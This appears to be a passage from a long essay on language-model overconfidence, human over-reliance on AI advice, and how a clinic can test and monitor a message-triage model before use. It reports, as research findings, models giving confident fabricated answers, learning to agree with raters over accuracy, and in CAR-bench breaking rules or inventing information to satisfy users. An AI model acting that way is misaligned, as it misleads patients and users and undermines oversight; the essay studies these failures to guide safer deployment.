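Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, tested whether models could tell when the correct option was missing or when a question was unanswerable. All twelve models had serious difficulty identifying questions they couldn't answer, and they gave confident answers even when no option was right. The models they tested are now old. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint that reanalyses the same test with GPT-5.5 and a smaller model, argues that different metacognitive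 abilities may not go together. If so, a model could have well-calibrated confidence on ordinary questions and still fail to notice that a question has no right answer.

A model's confidence score may fail to warn a doctor when a patient differs from those in the training data, which is when the doctor most needs a warning. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that his team saw models make fluent recommendations for such patients with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. This is a researcher's description, not a measured rate.

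Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both people and four language models tended to overestimate how well they would do on trivia, forecasts and a picture-guessing game. But people's confidence may be a better guide to which of their answers are wrong. As questions get easier, people typically become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* found this pattern in people answering trivia questions but not in GPT-4.

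### Why models guess

In one example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for a researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that has completed only the first stage of training will get at least about as large a share of such facts wrong as the share that appears only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the paper argues that the way benchmarks are usually scored discourages this.

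Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A responds "I don't know" to the other 30. Model B guesses and gets six of them right.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no deduction | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

With no deduction for errors, B ranks above A, and a developer who chooses between versions by this score will choose the one that guesses. A deduction of 3 points corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%. (The paper prints a deduction of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

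The paper proposes stating such thresholds in the main benchmarks, not just in special tests for false answers. A tester could then raise the threshold and check whether the model answers fewer questions and makes fewer errors. The model wouldn't have to state a percentage, which would often sound unnatural in conversation.

The argument doesn't show how much of current models' overconfidence comes from benchmarks that reward guessing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other explanations. One is a proof by Xu and others that no language model can be right on every possible input. The other is that people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them, so a model may learn to agree with people even when that makes its answers less accurate.

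Xu's proof doesn't show that false answers are unavoidable, because a model can decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never make anything up, but it would be of little use to a patient with an unusual question.

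### How readers judge an answer

Even when a model's internal probabilities are informative, most of that information doesn't reach the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Each person judged 40 answers. The table compares how well the models' internal probabilities and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones.

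| Model | Discrimination by the model's probabilities | Discrimination by readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only a little better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered, readers also thought the models were right much more often than they were. The choice of questions probably explains some of that overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%. Readers couldn't have known that the questions were chosen this way. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

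In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third set gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

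A model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one, so the explanation does little to help a reader who doesn't know the subject judge whether the answer is right. A detailed explanation from a person is better evidence, because someone who doesn't understand a subject usually struggles to explain it at length.

Retrieved text, like explanations, can make users too confident. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared several aids for judging whether claims were true. On a scale from 0 to 1, users' average confidence was above 0.6 even when their judgments were wrong, and it was higher with retrieved text than with a model's explanation alone. Sources let a careful reader check an answer, but they can also reassure someone who hasn't checked.

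*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar et al., 2024) reports a study in which 300 people without medical expertise rated answers from doctors and from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into more and less accurate ones. Participants rated even the less accurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they would be likely to follow them. They were rating answers to other people's questions, so they might have been more careful with their own health. If the model's answers were longer than the doctors', length may also explain some of the result.

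How human a system seems can also affect how much people trust it. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested a financial adviser chatbot with 1,256 people. Among participants who knew little about finance, those who saw the chatbot as more human-like tended to trust its competence more and see less risk in following its advice. The link with risk was reversed among participants who knew a lot about finance. These results suggest that a human-like manner is most reassuring to the people least able to check the advice, although the study measured perceptions and not investment decisions.

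### Professionals with a wrong answer in front of them

Expertise should help people catch wrong answers, since professionals can compare an answer with what they know. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work.

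The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interview notes pointed to a different conclusion. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 solved it, compared with 60 to 71% of those with it. Graders also rated the written recommendations of consultants with GPT-4 higher in quality, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a manager might have found the mistakes harder to spot.

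GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model might solve this problem easily. The result is still evidence of what skilled people do when a model is wrong. It doesn't show that the model made consultants worse overall, because the researchers deliberately chose a problem that was hard for the model.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested for it among 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others.

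This 12-point gap is the difference in scores between the group given partly wrong advice and the group given unaltered advice. The harm compared with having no advice may be smaller, because the unaltered advice may have raised the other group's score. A third group working without the model would have separated the two effects. The trial was also small. Half the cases in one group contained planted errors, probably far more than a doctor would meet in practice, although doctors who seldom meet errors also have less reason to stay alert for them.

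### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust algorithms too little. Anthis and colleagues describe earlier research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop using a simple algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Other studies find that people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Which preference people show seems to depend on the task, whether they can override the result, and how the researchers describe the system.

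When a model is accurate, a sceptical user can easily do worse than one who accepts every answer. Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a user rejects 50 of its 100 wrong answers and 90 of its 900 right ones. The user judges quite well, being five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but 90 of the 140 rejected answers were right. If the user's own answers to those 140 cases are right 60% of the time, the user gets 84 of them right. Added to the 810 right answers the user accepted, that makes 894, compared with 900 for accepting everything.

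Overriding a model improves accuracy only if the user is right more often than the model on the questions where they disagree. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so doctors might do better within their own specialty.

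Doubt is more useful when the user can get help. If the user in the example referred the 140 doubtful cases to a specialist who was right 95% of the time, the number of correct answers would rise to 943. A patient who distrusts a chatbot's advice therefore usually does better to ask a nurse or doctor than to pick another explanation for the symptoms.

### What helps at the point of use

One remedy is to have the model express its doubts in words. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers had much less confidence in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure". They then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal probabilities by keeping only the responses where the two matched. Readers' confidence became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the questions didn't become more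 accurate, because readers who could tell that an answer was doubtful still didn't know a better one.

In other settings, people can make better decisions when an AI expresses uncertainty. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and others, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a simulated AI search engine. When the search engine used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its errors. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, people accepted some wrong answers.

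A system can also send its less confident answers to a person for review. The success of this approach depends heavily on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the first table in this section, reviewing every answer with less than 95% confidence would cover half of the answers and catch 12 of the 22 errors. The other ten would reach the user with 95% confidence. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also holds back more right answers.

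Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's suggestion. Buçinca and others (2021) tested designs that, for example, made people decide for themselves first or wait for the suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The experiment used a simulated decision aid, not a language model. Penda's tool already partly follows this approach, because clinicians write their notes before it comments on them.

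The evidence for training is weaker. In the consulting experiment, the group that received a short overview of how to use GPT-4 did worse on the misleading problem than the group given GPT-4 alone. The doctors in Pakistan had much more training and were still misled, but there was no untrained group to show whether the course reduced the effect. At Penda, coaching changed clinicians' behaviour, but its aim was to make them act on the tool's alerts more often. Teaching people to recognise bad advice is a different task, and the training would have to include cases where the model is wrong.

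## How to decide and test a particular use

An organisation choosing a language model usually has an average score from a public benchmark or from the supplier's own tests. That average depends on the mix of cases in the test, so an organisation with a different mix will get a different average, even if the model does as well on each kind of case as it did in the test.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is right on 98% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. In a test where 90% of the cases are common, it scores

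0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 94.2%.

A referral clinic, where other doctors send the patients who puzzle them, might see the two kinds equally often. The same model would then be right only 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 79% of the time.

The average accuracy can also mislead a buyer whose mix of cases matches the test's. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 18 errors on the 900 common ones and 40 on the 100 rare ones. If an error does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the model must be right more than 90% of the time to do more good than harm. Its average accuracy of 94.2% is above that threshold, but its 60% accuracy on rare cases is far below it. The table scores the 1,000 cases by counting each correct answer as 1 and each error as −9.

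| Share of common and rare cases | Use the model for everything | Use it for common cases only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 420 | 720 |
| 50% and 50% | −1,100 | 400 |

With either mix, the organisation does better if it doesn't use the model for rare cases. That requires someone to recognise a rare case before relying on the model's answer, which is often the hard part.

### When users can't see the weak spots

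Gans, whose bridge with short and long spans illustrated jaggedness, has a mathematical model of this problem. He places all tasks along a line, so that tasks close together tend to have similar answers. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between from the nearest point on each side. For a task at distance d from one end of a gap of length X, its expected squared error is

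d(X − d) / X.

The error is 0 at either end of the gap and largest in the middle, and it averages X/6. Using the AI on a task is worth 1 − error/q, where q is small if mistakes are serious or hard to check. Not using it is worth 0. A user who could see the error on each task would use the AI only where the error was below q. Gans's "blind" user knows only the average error and has to use the AI for everything or nothing.

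A benchmark can understate that average error. If it has one question per gap, it counts long and short gaps equally, but tasks spread evenly along the line fall into long gaps more often. This makes the average error in use 1 + CV² times the benchmark's, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The bridge's spans have a mean of 5 metres and a standard deviation of 3, so CV is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.36, which gives the walker's average of 6.8 metres. If the points are completely random, CV is 1 and the average error in use is twice the benchmark's.

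An organisation that relies on such a benchmark will adopt some tools too early. With random points, a tool that only just looks worthwhile on the benchmark would have to halve its error before staff gained anything by using it for every task. Staff may also use the tool more than the organisation would like, because it saves them effort while the organisation bears the consequences of its errors.

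Checking is worthwhile if it costs less than the losses it prevents. Gans argues that it is most valuable when a tool is almost good enough to use unchecked, because an organisation can reject a terrible tool and an excellent one makes few errors. If the points in his model are random and the tool just breaks even when used unchecked, then by his formula a perfect check is worth about a third as much as a flawless answer, and a check that costs more than that isn't worthwhile.

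Gans measures no real system, and his pessimism about benchmarks depends on tasks arriving evenly along the line. A clinic that mostly treats common complaints might do better with a model than its benchmark score suggests. A revised version of the work, by Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a more general condition: losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the organisation relies most on the tasks the system handles worst. For error rates, the difference is the sum over all kinds of task of

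(share in use − share in benchmark) × error rate.

For the referral clinic, this is (0.5 − 0.9) × 0.02 + (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.40 = 15.2 percentage points, which is the drop from 94.2% to 79%. Gans recommends that suppliers report performance by category so that buyers can do this calculation with their own mix. Many buyers would have to count their cases to find out what their mix is.

### What the model would do, and what its errors would cost

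A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000 patient messages a month and wants a model to sort them into emergency, same-day and routine. About 20 of the messages are emergencies.

The clinic should start by listing the kinds of message it receives and what could go wrong with each. A nurse loses a minute if the model marks a repeat prescription as same-day, but a patient may die if it marks chest pain as routine. A single required success rate for sorting messages would be too strict for the prescriptions or too lax for the chest pain, so each kind of error needs its own maximum rate.

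The clinic also needs to know how well its staff sort messages now, because that is the alternative. It should write all these numbers down before the test, since people easily persuade themselves that a result is good enough once they have seen it.

### Cases from the place of use

Old messages from the clinic's inbox are better test material than exam questions. They reflect the clinic's actual mix of patients, and they include the misspellings, missing details and multiple problems in one message that exam writers remove. Clinicians should decide the correct category for each message without seeing the model's answer. If two clinicians disagree, the clinic may have to clarify its rules before it can grade a model against them.

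Even real messages leave out some of the job. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks only partly and unevenly cover the conditions in which organisations work, such as the need to coordinate with colleagues and the rules about who may decide what. At the clinic, for example, a colleague may already have phoned the patient, which the message alone wouldn't show.

The number of cases the clinic needs depends on how small an error rate it wants to demonstrate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n independent cases with no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e for which this chance is 5%:

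(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e is about 3/n. After 300 cases with no errors, the clinic can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If the model makes an error or two, the clinic needs more cases to be as confident of that.

| To show an error rate below | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 cases | 46 | 61 |
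| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers apply to each category separately. Of 300 random messages, only about six will be emergencies. If the model sorts all 300 correctly, its overall error rate is probably below 1%, but getting six emergencies right is consistent with missing as many as 39% of them. To show that the model misses fewer than 1%, the clinic needs about 300 emergencies, which take 15 months to arrive. The clinic can find past emergencies faster by searching its records for patients who went into hospital soon after they wrote, though it will overlook anyone who went elsewhere. If it adds extra emergencies to the test, it must weight each category by its real share of messages when it calculates the overall score.

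A test that allows no errors will also reject many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting 299 cases in a row right. A larger test that allows a few errors would reject fewer good models. The risk of passing a bad model grows with the number of categories. If a model's error rate is at the limit in each of ten categories, there is a 40% chance that it passes in at least one of them by luck.

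All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Thirty messages with ten rewordings each are much closer to 30 cases than to 300.

### Tests modelled on commonsense failures

A model's failure on the car wash question is weak evidence about whether it can sort patients' messages. The question is more useful as a pattern for tests the clinic can write about its own work.

Suppose the clinic also wants the model to offer appointments. A patient who lives 80 kilometres away asks for a blood test, which has to be done in person even though the distance suggests a video call. In the paired message, the same patient wants to discuss the results of a blood test, and a video call is fine. To test sorting, one message might describe a headache after a bad night's sleep. In the paired message, the patient adds that she hit her head yesterday and takes a blood thinner, which makes the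 message urgent.

The clinic can get many of these pairs by asking nurses and receptionists for cases where the usual answer is wrong. Each exception gives two test messages, one where it applies and one where it doesn't, and the model passes only if it gets both right. The clinic should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's name, spelling or politeness, and check that the answer stays the same.

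The clinic should score these messages separately from the ordinary sample. They contain far more traps than a normal day's messages, so they can show where the model is weak but not how often it will fail.

### Running the same case again

A model may give different answers to the same message, so a single run can make it look better or worse than it is. A single run also can't distinguish a model that has a 70% chance of getting each case right from one that always gets the same 70% of cases right. Over three independent runs, the first model will get a case right at least once 97% of the time, but all three times only 34% of the time (0.7³). For the second, both figures are 70%.

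*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this kind of consistency in assistants for car drivers. An assistant has 58 software tools, for jobs such as navigation and charging, and talks to a driver played by a language model. Some tasks are ordinary, some lack a tool or a piece of information that the assistant needs, and some are ambiguous (*TRACE*, 2026). The benchmark's main measure credits a task only if the assistant succeeds in each of three independent runs (*Policy as Code*, 2026). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of measure. In its tests, agents running on models like GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and they succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

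Kirmayr and colleagues found large gaps between occasional and consistent success on every kind of task. Even the best reasoning models consistently got less than half of the ambiguous tasks right, because they acted too early. When something needed for a task was missing, models often broke the rules or made up information to satisfy the driver. These results date from January 2026 and involve simulated drivers, so they don't show how often a current model would make these mistakes in a clinic. But the clinic can copy the design by deleting a necessary detail from some messages, such as when the pain began, and checking whether the model asks for it every time.

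Repeated runs also help in choosing between models. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), tests with only one run per question changed the order of four models 29.3% of the time. Some of those changes would hardly matter to a buyer, since two of the models differed by only 1.5 percentage points. However, repeated runs don't add new cases, so after three runs of 100 messages, n in the 3/n rule is still 100.

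### Handing uncertain cases to a person

The clinic can let the model sort only the messages it classifies with high confidence and send the rest to a nurse. *Coverage* is the share of cases the model handles alone. Lower coverage usually means fewer unchecked errors but more work for staff.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes 60 errors in 1,000 messages and the clinic sends the 200 least confident answers to a nurse. Those 200 might include 48 of the 60 errors if the confidence scores are informative, but only about 12 if the scores are unrelated to accuracy. The nurse also has to notice the errors. The table shows how many of the 60 remain if she corrects 90% or 25% of the errors sent to her.

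| | Nurse corrects 90% | Nurse corrects 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Informative confidence scores | 17 | 48 |
| Uninformative confidence scores | 49 | 57 |

The process works well only if the confidence scores are good and the nurse checks answers carefully. Good scores achieve little if she approves almost everything, and she can't correct errors that never reach her. There is a serious risk that automation bias will lead her to approve too much, as in the right-hand column, especially if she is busy and most of the answers she sees are right.

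Sending more messages to the nurse has diminishing returns. If the scores are informative, the next 200 messages might contain eight of the remaining 12 errors. She would do as much work as for the first 200 but find a sixth as many errors.

The clinic can test both the confidence level and the nurse's review before relying on them. It can count how many of the model's errors in the test set fall below the chosen confidence level. During a trial, it can also show the nurse some answers known to be wrong and count how many she corrects. If she corrects few, the clinic could have her sort each message before she sees the model's answer, though this would save her less time.

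Some messages should go to a person whatever the model's confidence. If the model did badly on messages about pregnancy, for example, the clinic can route all of them to a nurse. This works even if the confidence scores are useless, as long as the clinic can reliably identify which messages are about pregnancy.

Gans argues that evaluations should report coverage as well as performance, because a system that passes all its hard cases to people can score very well on the rest. Two suppliers who both claim 99% accuracy may offer very different products if one's system handles 90% of messages and the other's handles 40%.

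### From a silent trial to live use

After testing the model on old messages, the clinic can run it on new ones without letting anyone act on its output, which is called *shadow deployment*. This is among the evidence that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering for generative AI-enabled medical devices, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

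A shadow trial shows how well the model does with the current mix of patients, how long it takes to answer, and what happens when a record fails to load. Clinicians should review the messages where the model and the staff disagreed. They should also review a random sample of those where the two agreed, because both may have missed the same emergency.

A shadow trial can't show what people will do with the output, because nobody acts on it. In the Oxford trial, people often didn't adopt relevant suggestions they received, and at Penda the timing of the advice affected whether clinicians used it. The clinic therefore also needs a limited live stage, perhaps in one team or only for prescriptions. It should decide in advance what result would make it stop.

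Monitoring has to continue after that, but it is slow to detect rare errors. If the model misses 5% of emergencies, the clinic will see about one miss a month. If that rate doubles, the clinic will see about two, and it could take many months to distinguish the increase from bad luck. Changes in the share of messages the model marks as urgent, or in how often staff overrule it, are visible within days. They don't show whether the model has become worse, but they are a reason to check. Someone should also read a random sample of the messages marked routine, because these will include any emergencies the model missed, and staff won't be in a hurry to read them.

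The model may also change. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that many health products run on models their makers don't control. The supplier may update or discontinue the model, and each change can affect performance, so the clinic should keep its test cases and run them again whenever the model, the prompt or a connected tool changes. The prompt matters as much as the model, since Jo's four-step instructions worked in a short prompt and mostly failed inside a long one. The clinic should also keep the cases private so that they don't end up in training data, as the car wash question did.

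Retesting can reveal improvements as well as faults. In Gans's model, users who have learned to avoid a task get no new evidence about it, so they may never discover that a later version of the AI can do it. He assumes for this argument that updates never make the AI worse at any task. A clinic can't assume that, so it has to retest both the tasks it already trusts the AI with and the ones it doesn't.

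### What regulators require

How much evidence regulators ask for depends largely on what a product is for. In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device, so its makers don't have to show the FDA that it works. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's final guidance on this exclusion.

Software must meet four legal criteria to avoid being classed as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The CITI Program, a compliance training provider, summarises the other three: the software must work from medical information, support a clinician's decision without driving it, and let the clinician understand the reasons for its advice. Tools for patients and carers generally count as devices, so a symptom checker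 for the public faces stricter rules than a similar tool for doctors.

The FDA has recently loosened its approach. It will ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). In the same week of January it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports.

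The FDA has not yet settled what evidence it wants for devices that use generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about assessing risk, evaluating products before sale and monitoring them afterwards. According to Mondaq, the paper is not guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Its approach to evidence is based on how clinicians train and qualify. A maker would first test the device's knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then confirm that it works in real or clinically representative conditions. This confirmation could range from a test on past patients' data to a prospective study.

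The comparison with clinicians has the same weakness as the inference from exam success, so the second stage matters more. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November.

In the European Union, makers of medical devices must already provide clinical evidence under the Medical Devices Regulation, or performance evidence under a parallel regulation for diagnostic tests. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most medical devices that use AI. DLA Piper, a law firm, says makers will have to show compliance with both sets of rules, including conformity assessment and monitoring after sale.

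The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law now in force, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Taylor Wessing, another law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. MedTech Europe (2026), the medical device industry's trade body, wanted devices to meet the AI requirements through the existing device regulations alone. Lawmakers rejected this, so the two sets of duties will apply in parallel.

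A clinic can't learn from any of these rules how well a product will work for its own patients. The Legal 500 points out that a single marketing claim can change a product's legal status even if the technology stays the same. So two products could run on the same model and make the same errors, while the rules require evidence for only one.

### Whether testing costs too much

People may object that this testing is expensive and that patients lose out while it goes on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) makes a similar point about regulation. It supports judging devices by their independence and the consequences of errors, but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules because it represents device makers, among others,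 but patients do lose out when a useful tool is delayed.

For low-stakes uses, the objection is right, and a brief try-out is enough. Testing the message sorter takes a moderate amount of time. If a clinician needs two minutes to judge a message, 300 messages take ten hours, or 20 if two clinicians judge each one.

Whether a trial is worth the delay depends on how likely the tool is to be harmful. Suppose that a good tool would prevent one missed emergency a month, a bad one would cause five, and a three-month trial would always identify a bad one. The clinic could use the tool immediately for a year, or test it for three months and, if it is good, use it for the remaining nine. If the chance that the tool is bad is 10%, immediate use prevents 4.8 missed emergencies on average and testing first prevents 8.1. If the chance is 2%, immediate use prevents 10.6 and testing first prevents 8.8.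 The two options are about equal at 5%. This assumes that without a trial nobody would notice a bad tool all year, so good monitoring would make immediate use more attractive.

A clinic with strong evidence from similar clinics may therefore be right to skip a long trial of its own, but an exam score alone doesn't justify skipping one. A trial can also give some patients the possible benefit while researchers measure it, as Penda's trials did.

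The objection is most serious for small clinics and rare emergencies. Few clinics can collect 300 emergencies, and they shouldn't all have to. Several clinics with similar patients could pool their cases, and suppliers could report results by category, as Gans suggests. Until that evidence exists, a small clinic can let the model sort requests for repeat prescriptions and appointments, and have a nurse read every message that mentions a symptom.
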